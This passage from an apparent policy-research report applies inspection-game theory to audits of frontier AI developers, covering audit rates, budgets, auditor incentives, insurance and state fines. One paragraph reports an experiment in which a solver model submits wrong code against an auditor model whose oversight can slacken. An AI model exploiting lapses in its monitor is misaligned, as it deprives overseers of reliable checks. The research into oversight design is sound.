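A margin also protects against underestimating the developer's gain. A rate of 0.30 deters any gain up to 12 and costs 0.05 more than a rate of 0.25. The extra 0.05 is worth paying if the chance that the gain is 12 instead of 10 is above 1 in 16,000, or above 1 in 16 million if L is 1,000,000. So although L has no effect on the threshold, it has a large effect on how far above the estimated threshold a careful regulator should set the rate.

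The margin can become large when gains vary widely. With the earlier exponential distribution of gains (mean 3) and an L of 1,000, the best committed audit rate is 0.66, compared with 0.50 in equilibrium. The committed regulator audits more because it counts the violations its announcement prevents as well as those its audits catch. At the committed rate, about 1 developer in 7,000 still violates, and the total expected loss is 0.73 instead of 1.25. At an L of 100,000, the best committed rate is 0.96, compared with 0.85 in equilibrium.

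Some violations therefore remain even under the best policy. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that when applicants differ in how much they lose if caught, the best uniform audit rate deters only some of them. They conclude that the remaining cheating does not mean the audits have failed. That conclusion is less reassuring when a failure would be catastrophic, since a single tolerated violation could cause the catastrophe.

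### Keeping the promise

Once the developer complies, the regulator is tempted to skip audits that would find nothing. If the developer expects it to skip them, both return to the mixed equilibrium, with a loss of 1.25. The whole gain from committing first therefore depends on carrying out audits that look wasteful at the time.

Von Stengel suggests deciding whether to inspect with a "roulette wheel" or another device whose probability the inspectee can verify. Suppose the regulator draws separately for each of 20 developers, with a 0.25 probability of auditing each one. It would average five audits a year, but chance alone would produce three or fewer in more than a fifth of years. A regulator that had quietly cancelled two audits could therefore attribute the shortfall to chance. If it instead draws exactly five names in a public lottery, each developer still faces a probability of 0.25,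 and anyone can see whether all five audits took place.

Moving the cost away from the regulator, as the Illinois act does, also weakens the temptation. But it is much harder to observe how thorough audits are than how often they happen. The developer is deterred only if the audit rate times the detection power is at least b/F = 0.2. If an auditor that expects to find nothing does half the work and its detection power drops to 0.4, the audit rate needed for deterrence doubles to 0.50, so a regulator that keeps its promise to audit at a rate of 0.25 no longer deters the developer.

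A regulator may also keep its promise out of self-interest. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studies a single long-run inspector facing a population of potential offenders with short horizons and limited rationality. He shows that a forward-looking inspector gets the same payoff as one that could commit to an inspection probability. This is probably because offenders respond to the enforcement they have experienced, so even an audit that finds nothing reduces later violations, a benefit that a short-sighted inspector ignores.

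It is doubtful that this result carries over well to frontier AI. The regulated companies are few, sophisticated and long-lived, and each has the resources to test the regulator's resolve. When L is large, the expected harm while the regulator builds its reputation is also large. If 1% of developers violated for one period before learning that the regulator was serious, the expected uncaught harm per developer would be 8, equal to the cost of 32 periods of audits. At an L of 1,000,000, it would be 8,000. A regulator facing losses of this size has good reason to want a binding rule from the start.

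Patience also helps only if the inspector wants compliance. Von Stengel's result requires that the inspector prefer compliance to violation at the threshold rate. The regulator in the running example meets this condition because it loses 0.25 if developers comply and 800.25 if they violate. An auditing body that bore none of L and earned a bounty for each violation it caught would not meet it. At the threshold rate of 0.25, it would spend the same on audits whether or not developers complied, but it would collect bounties only if they violated. It would therefore do best to announce a rate just below the threshold. Andreozzi (2008) found that a forward-looking inspector might tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one, and this auditing body is an example.

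### One audit budget for several developers

To deter several developers, the regulator must audit each one at a rate that meets its deterrence threshold. If the thresholds add up to no more than the number of audits the regulator can carry out, it can deter everyone, and L does not affect the rates. If they add up to more, some developers will not be deterred, and the possible losses determine which ones.

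Suppose developer A gains 10 from violating while B and C gain 20 each, with the usual penalty and detection power. Their thresholds are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.50, which total 1.25, but the regulator can carry out only one audit. It can randomly choose which developer to audit, using any probabilities that add up to 1. The table shows four possible announcements when L is 1,000 for each developer.

| Rates for A, B and C | Who violates | Expected uncaught harm |
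|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | A, B and C | 2,200 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | B and C | 1,467 |
| 0, 0.50, 0.50 | A | 1,000 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | C | 800 |

In the first row, the regulator reduces every rate by the same proportion. This deters none of the developers, though it looks fair. In the last row, the regulator audits A and B often enough to deter them and uses its remaining audits on C. These do not deter C, but they catch a fifth of its violations. B and C are interchangeable here, so deterring C instead of B would work equally well.

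Now suppose that B and C could each cause a loss of 2,000. Expected harm would be 1,600 if the regulator left out C and 1,000 if it left out A, so it should stop auditing A and deter the other two. In general, it should leave out A when A's possible loss is less than 0.8 times the smaller of the other two losses.

Only the ratios between the three losses matter for this choice, so the best rates would be the same if all three were a thousand times larger. This helps a regulator of AI developers because experts who disagree by orders of magnitude about the absolute risk may still agree on whose models are the most dangerous. But the size of L matters a great deal for the budget. Another quarter of an audit would cost 0.25 and reduce expected harm by 800, or by 800,000 if each loss were 1,000,000.

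The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Suppose each of 100 identical developers is deterred only if its chance of being audited is at least 0.25. Ten audits spread evenly give each developer a chance of 0.1 and deter none of them. The same ten audits deter 40 developers if the regulator announces a rate of 0.25 for those 40 and does not audit the other 60. Lando and Shavell (2004), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, show that concentrating enforcement on one group can be better than spreading it evenly, even when violations are equally common in every group. Their example is a higher tax audit rate in one region than in another.

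If leaving the same developer out every year seems unfair, the regulator could hold a lottery each year to decide whether B or C is left out, but it has to announce the result before they decide whether to comply. If it kept the result secret, each would face an average audit rate of 0.375, below their threshold of 0.50. Both would violate, and the expected harm would rise from 800 to 1,400.

Police crackdowns, which are temporary periods of intense surveillance, follow this logic. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that crackdowns at random times can be part of an optimal policy, and find support for their theory in Belgian data on speeding. An earlier version, *Estimating Deterrence Effects Using Random Crackdowns*, describes crackdowns that the police announce in advance. The harm done between crackdowns is tolerable for speeding, but a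 regulator that left a frontier developer unaudited for a year would be openly accepting a violation. That is probably a better reason to increase the audit budget than to assign audits by lottery.

A regulator can also go wrong by announcing a total number of audits instead of a rate for each developer. In the earlier example from Das and colleagues, suppose there are 100 claimants and 20 audits, all used on claims to the larger payment. If everyone is honest, 50 people claim it and each faces an audit rate of 0.40, which is high enough to deter lying. If all 100 claim it, the rate drops to 0.20 and lying becomes worthwhile. Both outcomes are equilibria with the same number of audits, because each additional liar lowers the others' chance of being audited. Das and colleagues plan for the equilibrium in which everyone claims the larger payment, which remains possible in this example unless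 the auditor can conduct more than 25 audits.

AI developers would face the same incentives if they could classify their own models as low-risk and the regulator had a fixed number of audits to check those classifications. A budget that looked ample while most developers were honest could prove too small once many of them began to misclassify. If the loss from each false classification is catastrophic, the regulator should set its budget for the case in which every developer misclassifies its models.

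### One developer with several ways to violate

The calculation changes when a single party chooses where to break the rules. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) starts from a hospital whose employees might look at patients' records without permission. The defender can audit one of n targets, such as accesses to records. A single adversary learns the audit probabilities and attacks the target that suits it best. The defender also chooses how harsh the punishment is. A harsh punishment leaves the defender worse off whether or not anyone breaks the rules, because fear of punishment harms the workplace.

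Blocki and colleagues find the best policy by solving a separate problem for each of the n targets. In each problem, they assume that the adversary will attack that target, and they find the audit probabilities and punishment that are best for the defender while keeping that target the adversary's preferred choice. They then compare the n solutions and choose the one that is best for the defender.

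Suppose A, B and C are now three safety measures at one developer, which will skip at most one of them. A single audit still cannot deter every violation, but the regulator can set the audit rates at about 0.17, 0.42 and 0.42, so that skipping any one of the three is worth 3.33 to the developer. If the regulator then lowers B's rate slightly, the developer will skip B, and the expected uncaught harm will be about 667. That is less than the 800 with three separate developers, because a single developer skips only one measure.

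L now determines which violation the regulator should steer the developer towards. If skipping C could cause a loss of 1,000,000 and skipping A or B only 1,000, the expected harm is still about 667 as long as the developer prefers to skip B. Keeping the harm that low depends heavily on knowing the developer's gains. If the regulator underestimated the gain from skipping C by 1, the developer would skip C instead, and the expected harm would be about 667,000.

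The three thresholds add up to 62.5/F, so raising the penalty F from 50 to 62.5 would make one audit enough to deter all three violations. In the game of Blocki and colleagues, the defender would weigh this benefit against the downsides of harsher punishment, and should accept more of them the larger L is. A regulator cannot raise the penalty if statute fixes it.

*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) adds several auditors, each of whom can examine only some of the targets, and allows a different punishment for each target. The regulator is then constrained by which auditors can check which targets, as well as by its total budget. Suppose that two measures have thresholds of 0.6 and can be checked only by a biosecurity specialist, while a third has a threshold of 0.25 and can be checked by any auditor. The thresholds add up to 1.45, and a regulator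 with one specialist and one generalist can carry out two audits. It still cannot deter all three violations, because the specialist would have to carry out 1.2 audits and can carry out only one.

These models are Stackelberg security games. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using them to assign scarce AI evaluators to areas such as coding, medicine and law. Kim and colleagues note that the US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and Los Angeles International Airport have already used such games to plan patrols. Developers would rarely know an auditor's exact probabilities, but Kim and colleagues regard full knowledge as a cautious assumption, since a policy that works against a fully informed developer should also work against a partly informed one. They also acknowledge that rare, severe failures are hard to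 quantify, and the allocation in these models depends on those estimates.

An auditor that announces where it will look also tells a developer where it can safely do less. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model a developer that divides its safety work among several kinds of harm after learning how closely the auditor will monitor each one. Their worked example has three kinds of harm, and society cares three times as much about the first as about either of the others. When the auditor monitors all three equally, the developer puts 0.177 units of effort into each. When the auditor shifts most of its attention to the first, the developer raises its effort there to 0.375 and cuts it to 0.049 on each of the others. Total harm, weighted by how much society cares about each kind, falls by only about 5%.

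## Do real auditors and audited parties behave as the theory predicts?

Real auditors and audited parties follow the theory only partly. In laboratory inspection games, people respond to the other side's behaviour, but they also respond to their own payoffs. In a mixed equilibrium, a player's payoffs should affect only the opponent's behaviour. Violations therefore continue at audit rates that should deter them in theory, and inspectors with more at stake inspect more. Both departures from the theory give a regulator facing a large loss L a reason to audit well above the deterrence threshold.

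### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the game that Tsebelis had used to argue against the economics of crime. They recruited 196 subjects at the University of Leipzig. After the subjects earned money in a quiz, half played potential thieves and half played inspectors for 30 rounds. In each round, two potential thieves could steal from each other, and each was assigned one inspector. A theft earned the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost the inspector 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft.

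The penalty was 6 points in 15 of the rounds and 25 in the other 15. One experiment started with the low penalty and the other with the high one. In theory, thieves are indifferent when the inspection rate is 5/6 (83%) under the low penalty and 5/25 (20%) under the high one. Inspectors are indifferent when the theft rate is 5/10, so the theft rate should stay at 50% under both penalties. The subjects made 5,880 decisions, and the observed ranges below cover the middle half of the round averages.

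| Penalty and experiment | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points, low penalty first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| 6 points, high penalty first | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| 25 points, low penalty first | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| 25 points, high penalty first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

Judging by the midpoints of these ranges, the heavier penalty cut thefts by about 20 percentage points, although the theory predicted no change. It cut inspections by 10 to 17 points, compared with a predicted fall of 63. So inspectors checked less often when the penalty rose, as Tsebelis expected, but the drop was not nearly enough to cancel the penalty's effect on theft.

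The results under the high penalty are a problem for a regulator that relies on the deterrence threshold. Inspectors checked about twice as often as the 20% threshold required, and a theft lost the thief 4 to 7 points on average, yet subjects still stole in a third to a half of cases. A frontier developer with lawyers and a compliance department would presumably calculate better than people playing for a few euros, but even a few such mistakes could do enormous harm.

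Another experiment comes closer to the question about L, because a larger loss gives the regulator a stronger reason to audit. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) also divided its 200 subjects into citizens who could steal and inspectors who could check on them. In theory, stronger incentives for inspectors should have reduced thefts and left the inspection rate unchanged. Thefts did fall, but inspections also rose.

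Section 2's result that L has no effect on the equilibrium audit rate therefore doesn't describe these inspectors very well. They acted partly on the intuition that higher stakes call for more checking. When a missed violation is catastrophic, this mistake is fairly harmless, since an unnecessary audit costs 1 and skipping a needed one can cost hundreds.

### Players that learn by trial

Rauhut and Junker also simulated the game with artificial players that estimate the other side's behaviour from experience. Players that made no random errors reproduced the equilibrium rates on average, but their thefts and inspections swung widely over time. Adding a little randomness reduced the swings. The simulations came closest to the human data when chance and calculation had roughly equal weight in each decision. Errors in judging the other side's behaviour did not reproduce the data alone.

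Training AI models against each other raises a similar problem. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a solver model that answers prompts and an auditor model that decides whether to check the answers. Under their main assumptions, the game has a single mixed equilibrium, in which the audit rate equals the solver's gain from a bad answer divided by the difference between its reward and its punishment, much like b/F. But this equilibrium is in general not a stable attractor, so training does not necessarily pull the models towards it, and auditing can slacken once the solver behaves well.

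This instability is a mathematical property of the game. Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, which used a small Qwen coding model for both roles, tested whether repeatedly changing the rewards during training could remedy it. The share of tasks on which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29% with changing rewards but stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards. On a separate coding benchmark, the share was 57% with changing rewards and 84% with a fixed reward for correctness. Some of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer more often, and each method had only one training run. A regulator could similarly adjust auditors' pay when auditing slackens, but it usually can't change penalties fixed by statute.

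### What potential violators believe about audits

A committed audit rate deters only developers that know about it. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) measured what people believe about monitoring they cannot see. Their preregistered online experiment had 675 subjects in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points intended for the German Red Cross. An enforcer chose a detection probability between 0.25 and 0.85, and higher probabilities cost more. The potential taker saw the sanction, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, but not the detection probability. Depending on the group, the enforcer, another player or a computer set the sanction.

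Enforcers tended to monitor more at higher sanctions when a person had chosen the sanction, whereas the equilibrium prediction is that heavier penalties lead to fewer audits. Their monitoring did not rise with the sanction when the computer drew it at random.

Potential takers did not notice the difference. Their average estimate of the detection probability changed by at most about 0.05 between the lowest and the highest sanction. About a third thought higher sanctions came with more monitoring, and another third thought they came with less. Their estimates were off by 0.33 to 0.38 on average, which is a large error given that, at the highest sanction, taking the money pays only if the detection probability is below 0.44. Higher sanctions did reduce taking, apparently because of their size and not because anyone inferred that detection was more likely.

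Nobody in the experiment could see the detection probability, so the results cannot show how much announcing it would have helped. They do suggest that a regulator shouldn't expect developers to work out its audit rate from the penalties. If the regulator audits at a rate of 0.50 but a developer believes the rate is 0.20, the developer violates, and the expected uncaught harm is 600. Publishing the number of audits it carries out each year would cost the regulator almost nothing compared with that harm.

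### The best audit rate when developers respond imperfectly

To see what imperfect response does to the best audit rate, suppose that the developer violates with probability

v = 1/(1 + exp(λ(qdF − b)))

The number λ measures how sharply the developer responds to payoffs. If λ is zero, the developer violates half the time whatever the regulator does. If λ is very large, it nearly always chooses the option with the higher payoff, as in the basic model. With λ = 0.5 and the usual values, the exponent is 20q − 5. At the deterrence threshold, q = 0.25, the exponent is zero, so the developer violates half the time and the expected uncaught harm is 400.

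A regulator that can commit chooses the q that minimises audit spending plus uncaught harm, cq + v(1 − dq)L.

| Catastrophic loss L | Best audit rate | Violation rate | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 1 in 9,500 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 1 in 78,000 | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | 0.92 | 1 in 610,000 | 0.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 3.3 million | 1.06 |

The best audit rate now depends on L, but only weakly: each tenfold increase in L adds about 0.1. The reason is that equal additions to the audit rate divide violations by equal factors. Once violations are rare, v is close to exp(−λ(qdF − b)), so an extra 0.115 on the audit rate cuts violations to a tenth. At the best rate, the last small increase in auditing costs as much as the harm it prevents:

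c = vL(λdF(1 − dq) + d)

If L grows tenfold, v has to fall to roughly a tenth to restore the balance, which takes about another 0.115 of auditing. Solving for the audit rate makes the logarithm visible:

q ≈ b/(dF) + ln(kL/c)/(λdF), where k = λdF(1 − dq) + d

The increases in the table are slightly smaller than 0.115 because k falls as q rises. More frequent auditing leaves fewer violations uncaught, so deterring the rest brings a little less benefit.

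The rate reaches 1 when L is about 680,000. Above that, the regulator can't add audits at this detection power, and the uncaught harm grows in proportion to L, from 0.06 when L is 1,000,000 to 61 when L is a billion.

The equilibrium audit rate depends on L even when the regulator can't commit to an audit rate. The regulator is still indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the violation rate v equals c/(dL), but a developer that responds imperfectly violates that rarely only if audits are frequent enough. The equilibrium audit rate is 0.58 when L is 1,000 and 0.93 when L is 1,000,000. The formula for v also fits a population of developers that respond perfectly but whose gains vary around 10 with a standard deviation of about 3.6. A regulator that sees only the violation rate can't tell mistakes from hidden differences in gain, but it doesn't need to distinguish them to set the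 audit rate.

λ matters more than L. At λ = 2, the best audit rate to commit to rises only from 0.39 to 0.47 as L goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000. At λ = 0.1, the regulator should audit every time even when L is 1,000, and the expected uncaught harm is still 9.5.

The value of 0.5 looks optimistic compared with the Leipzig data. If the noise that best fitted those subjects also applied to the developer in the running example, its violation rate would be two thirds of 1 − q. At an audit rate of 0.71, it would violate 19% of the time, compared with 1 in 9,500 in the table, and the regulator should audit every time for any L above 7.5. The shape of the noise is also an assumption, as Rauhut and Junker acknowledge for their own model. Their model predicts no violations at an audit rate of 1, while the formula above always predicts some. A regulator facing a catastrophic loss needs to know which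 shape is right for violations that happen once in 10,000 decisions, and data on people who steal about half the time cannot settle that.

### Auditors who bear little of the loss

The rates above assume that whoever decides how much to audit counts the whole loss L. If an auditing firm instead bears only a share s of that loss, through its reputation or legal liability, the violation rate in the mixed equilibrium becomes c/(dsL), and the expected uncaught harm rises from 1.00 to 1/s. When the auditor bears 1% of a loss of 1,000, the developer violates in one case out of eight, and society's expected uncaught harm is 100. An auditor that bears 0.1% has only 1 at stake, less than the 1.25 needed to justify an audit, so it never audits and the developer always violates.

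The damage is smaller if the developer responds imperfectly and the auditor can commit. The auditor with a 1% share then chooses a rate of 0.49 instead of 0.71, because its best rate depends only on the logarithm of its stake. This saves 0.22 on audits but raises society's total expected loss about sevenfold, from 0.75 at the rate best for society to about 5.2.

Paying the auditor for each violation it catches is an obvious remedy, but whether it helps depends on who moves first. Suppose the auditor loses 10 from a missed violation and receives a bounty of 30 for a catch. If both sides move at the same time, raising the bounty to 50 lowers the violation rate from 1 in 32 to 1 in 48, the same direction of effect as in Rauhut's experiment. If the auditor announces its audit rate first, the same increase can move the audited party from full compliance to certain violation, as with the bounty-paid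 auditing body described earlier. At the threshold audit rate of 0.25, the auditor loses an average of 8 per violation from misses and earns an average of 6 in bounties when the bounty is 30 or 10 when it is 50, so it gains from violations only at the higher bounty.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) reaches a related conclusion about markets in which AI companies must buy oversight from private regulators. In its model, each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection, and companies see this choice before deciding how safe to be. A regulator that invests may persuade companies to behave safely, in which case it catches nobody and earns no bounties to cover its costs. Under bounties, an effective regulator can therefore end up worse off than one that doesn't invest and so avoids those costs. A flat payment doesn't encourage investment either, because regulators receive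 it whether or not they invest.

Bova and colleagues instead recommend "Vigilant Incentives", under which the government pays private regulators unless it finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. Regulators can therefore earn their fee by deterring violations, but risk losing it if they are careless. In their simulations of 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy successful strategies, Bova and colleagues find that these payments keep good regulators in the market. Payments that are too generous can slow companies whose work carries little risk, though the researchers accept more of this slowdown when a failure would do great harm to outsiders.

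The weak point is that somebody has to discover what the private regulator missed. If only a disaster reveals the miss, and 1 violation in 100 leads to disaster, the fee at risk must be at least 100 times the extra cost of a thorough audit. The penalty would also arrive after the harm. Bova and colleagues say the government would need a strong monitoring capacity of its own. It could use that capacity to re-audit a sample of the private regulators' clients.

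### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most current arrangements, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that reports a violation can lose the client, which works like a negative bounty. If the auditor would lose 10 by missing a violation but 20 in future business by reporting it, the auditor is better off not finding the violation. Its detection power is then likely to fall even if the number of audits stays the same.

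Some evaluators already feel this pressure. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful if they want companies to let them back in. This is second-hand, but it fits the incentives. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai points out that the White House accord doesn't define who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter qualifications, but the omissions are real.

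One side of the 2026 dispute wants the government to license private verifiers. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that government is too slow to keep up with the technology and companies can't be trusted to assess themselves. It says officials should set the safety outcomes and licensed experts should test whether models meet them, using their own methods instead of only checking that a company did what it promised. Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms. It also criticises OpenAI's proposal because it would let developers hire their own auditors without a government-licensed corps of evaluators.

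Critics reply that a licence doesn't make an auditor strict. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies had government certification too, but banks paid for the ratings and could take their business to a more lenient competitor. The penalties came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl also notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined only $745,000.

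Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, adds that governments would use private verifiers because they lack expertise, but would need much of that same expertise to spot lenient verifiers. Fathom could reasonably answer that checking a sample of a verifier's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it, though the government would still need some very good ones.

Pooled funding and random assignment could both make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. Assigning auditors at random would keep a developer from shopping for an easy one. Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve testing methods. It is probably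 still justified for the most dangerous models, because auditors who depend on clients may compete on leniency as much as on skill. Under either reform, an auditor would no longer lose business by reporting a violation, but it would still not bear any of L.

### Insurance as a way to make the checker bear the loss

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes mandatory liability insurance for this purpose. An insurer that covers the harm a developer causes loses money if it underestimates the risk. It could hire the same specialists a licensed verifier would, charge careless developers more and make cover conditional on fixing problems. Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing body that began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned.

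However, an insurer can't lose more than its capital. Take the earlier case of a disaster that would do 100,000 in damage and follows an uncaught violation 1 time in 100, so that L is 1,000. An insurer with 20,000 in capital would expect to lose only 200 from an uncaught violation. If it decides how often to audit and can't commit to a rate, the equilibrium violation rate is 1 in 160 and the expected uncaught harm is 5. That is more than the 1.00 with a regulator that counts the whole loss, but far less than the 100 with an auditor that bears 1% of it.

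If the possible damage grows a thousandfold, the insurer's stake is still 200. The violation rate stays at 1 in 160, and the expected uncaught harm rises to 5,000. Insurance therefore works least well for catastrophic harms. Weil concedes this. He wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, with public oversight of the risks that premiums don't cover. He also argues that many precautions against insurable losses, such as better containment during testing, make catastrophes less likely. That is plausible for a cyberattack that escalates, but less so for a danger that produces no smaller losses first.

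Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draw on evidence from cyber insurance to doubt that insurers would manage even the ordinary risks well. Companies often kept attacks secret, so insurers lacked data, and a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise. Many insurers still assess security with questionnaires, partly because clients dislike intrusive checks, and set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry. A developer whose premium is set this way can't lower it by investing in safety. Because developers can shop for insurers too, insurers face the same pressure to keep assessments light that Weil fears among licensed verifiers.

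Weil answers the shopping problem by arguing that a lenient insurer eventually pays for its mistakes. This is convincing for losses that happen every few years, but much less so for one that may never happen during an executive's career. For larger losses, he suggests making every frontier developer liable for a share of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators are for a reactor accident. Six developers with 20,000 each could cover the 100,000 in the example, and each would have a reason to care how well the others were audited. If the damage were 100 million, they could cover about 0.1% of it.

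## When can no audit rate deter the developer?

No audit rate can deter a developer whose gain from violating is larger than the average penalty it would pay if an audit were certain. The deterrence threshold, b/(dF), is then above 1, and an audit rate is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. Deterrence is therefore possible only if

dF ≥ b

In the running example, dF is 40, so a regulator that audits every time can deter gains up to 40 but no higher. Deterring the usual gain of 10 requires a penalty of at least 12.5 when detection power is 0.8, or a detection power of at least 0.2 when the penalty is 50. The catastrophic loss L does not appear in this condition, so a larger L does not raise the limit.

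Commitment doesn't help in the earlier case with a penalty of only 10, because the developer violates even when it is sure of an audit. The regulator still audits every time, which costs 1 and stops four violations in five. Its expected loss is 1 + 0.2L, which is 201 when L is 1,000 and 200,001 when L is 1,000,000. With a penalty of 50 and commitment, its expected loss would be 0.25 for either value of L. In this case with a penalty of 10, an audit that comes too late to stop the harm gives no protection.

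When gains vary, the developers whom no audit rate can deter are those with the most to gain. Under the exponential distribution used earlier (mean 3), only about 1 developer in 620,000 gains more than 40, but 7% gain more than 8. With a penalty of 10, those 7% violate even when an audit is certain, and the expected uncaught harm per developer is about 14 when L is 1,000.

### What the current fines can deter

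New York, Illinois and California have laws that fine a developer for failing to follow its own safety framework. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). Illinois sets the same maximums (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 0538*). California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

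If an audit were certain and the developer had nothing else to lose, each fine could deter a gain of at most 0.8 times its size, where 0.8 is the audit's detection power.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it can deter |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $0.8 million |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | $2.4 million |
| California, any violation | $1 million | $0.8 million |
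| New York before its 2026 amendment, first violation | $10 million | $8 million |
| New York before its 2026 amendment, later violations | $30 million | $24 million |
| California, earlier version of the bill | $10 million | $8 million |

The laws apply these fines to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company of that size takes in $0.8 million in about 14 hours, so a violation that brings a release forward by a few days could be worth more than the fine. The earlier maximum fines, reported in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and a California State Assembly committee analysis, would have deterred gains ten times as large, which is still not much for a frontier developer.

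The real limits could be lower or higher than those in the table. The fines depend on the severity of the violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. If developers expect the attorney general to sue and win half the time, the limit for a first violation drops to $0.4 million. A court might instead raise the limit by counting one episode as several violations, but to deter a gain of $100 million in California, the attorney general would have to prove 125 violations at the maximum fine.

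Illinois also fines a developer that fails to commission its annual audit, with the same maximums of $1 million and then $3 million. A missing audit would almost certainly be noticed, but a developer that expected the audit to uncover something that would cost it much more than the fine would do better to skip the audit and pay. Illinois's company-level audit rate of 1 therefore depends on developers having other reasons to cooperate.

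### What else a caught developer loses

If an audit is certain and detection power is 0.8, deterring a violation that would gain the developer $100 million requires that being caught cost it at least $125 million. A $1 million fine is less than 1% of that, so the state laws can deter violations with large gains only through the other losses that follow from being caught.

Blocking a release is probably the most effective of these because it takes away the gain itself. The developer then keeps b only if no audit catches it, and the deterrence threshold becomes b/(d(b + F)), or 0.21 in the running example. The feasibility limit changes much more. If the regulator always audits, it can deter any gain up to dF/(1 − d), which is 200 instead of 40. Combined with blocking, a $1 million fine could deter a gain of $4 million. If the block also cost the developer a month of its $500 million annual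 revenue, about $42 million, the limit would be around $170 million.

The penalty sections of the three state laws provide for fines and do not mention halting a release. Illinois does forbid large developers from operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, but the penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid fees.

Damage to the developer's reputation could cost far more than any fine. In Illinois, customers and investors could learn of a violation from the published audit summary, although the summary only has to be high-level. A developer earning $10 billion a year would lose $100 million if 1% of its business went elsewhere. Nobody knows whether customers would react that strongly to a skipped safety test that hurt no one.

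According to Lawfare, developers already have a general legal duty to take reasonable care, and may have to pay damages if their negligence causes physical harm or property damage. The Illinois act leaves such duties in place. But if an audit catches a violation before it causes harm, there is no injury to sue over, so liability adds little to F. It increases what the developer loses in a disaster, but that loss has an upper bound.

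### When the penalty is more than the developer owns

A company can't pay a fine larger than its assets, even if a legislature raises the maximum to billions of dollars. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses parties that cannot pay their full liability. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. In the audit game, the developer's assets therefore cap the fine F. If the developer owns 11, even auditing every time can deter only gains of up to 8.8.

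In Shavell's model, an injurer decides how much care to take. The best level for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm from accidents. An injurer that would have to pay for every accident, but owns less than the harm, counts only its own assets as the possible loss, so it takes too little care. If its assets are low enough, it takes none. It may also take up activities that it should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility that has only $100 million to lose and therefore builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

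The problem is less severe if the developer pays only when it was negligent. Suppose a developer owns 1,500 and gains 10 by violating, and the probability of a disaster that would do 100,000 in damage is 1% if it violates and 0.4% if it complies. Under strict liability, a disaster costs the developer everything it owns whether or not it complied. Complying therefore reduces its expected payment from 15 to 6, and this saving of 9 is less than the 10 it gains by violating. Under a negligence rule, complying reduces the expected payment from 15 to zero, so the developer complies. This works only if a court can later establish whether the developer took the required measures, and an audit report is good evidence of that.

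The damage from an AI disaster could far exceed the developer's assets. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the US. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses about $20 billion as a practical test of whether a frontier developer is judgment-proof, since insurers could feasibly cover most or all of that amount. A developer that could pay $20 billion would cover 16% of the damage from a Katrina-scale disaster and about 0.1% of the cost of a pandemic-scale one.

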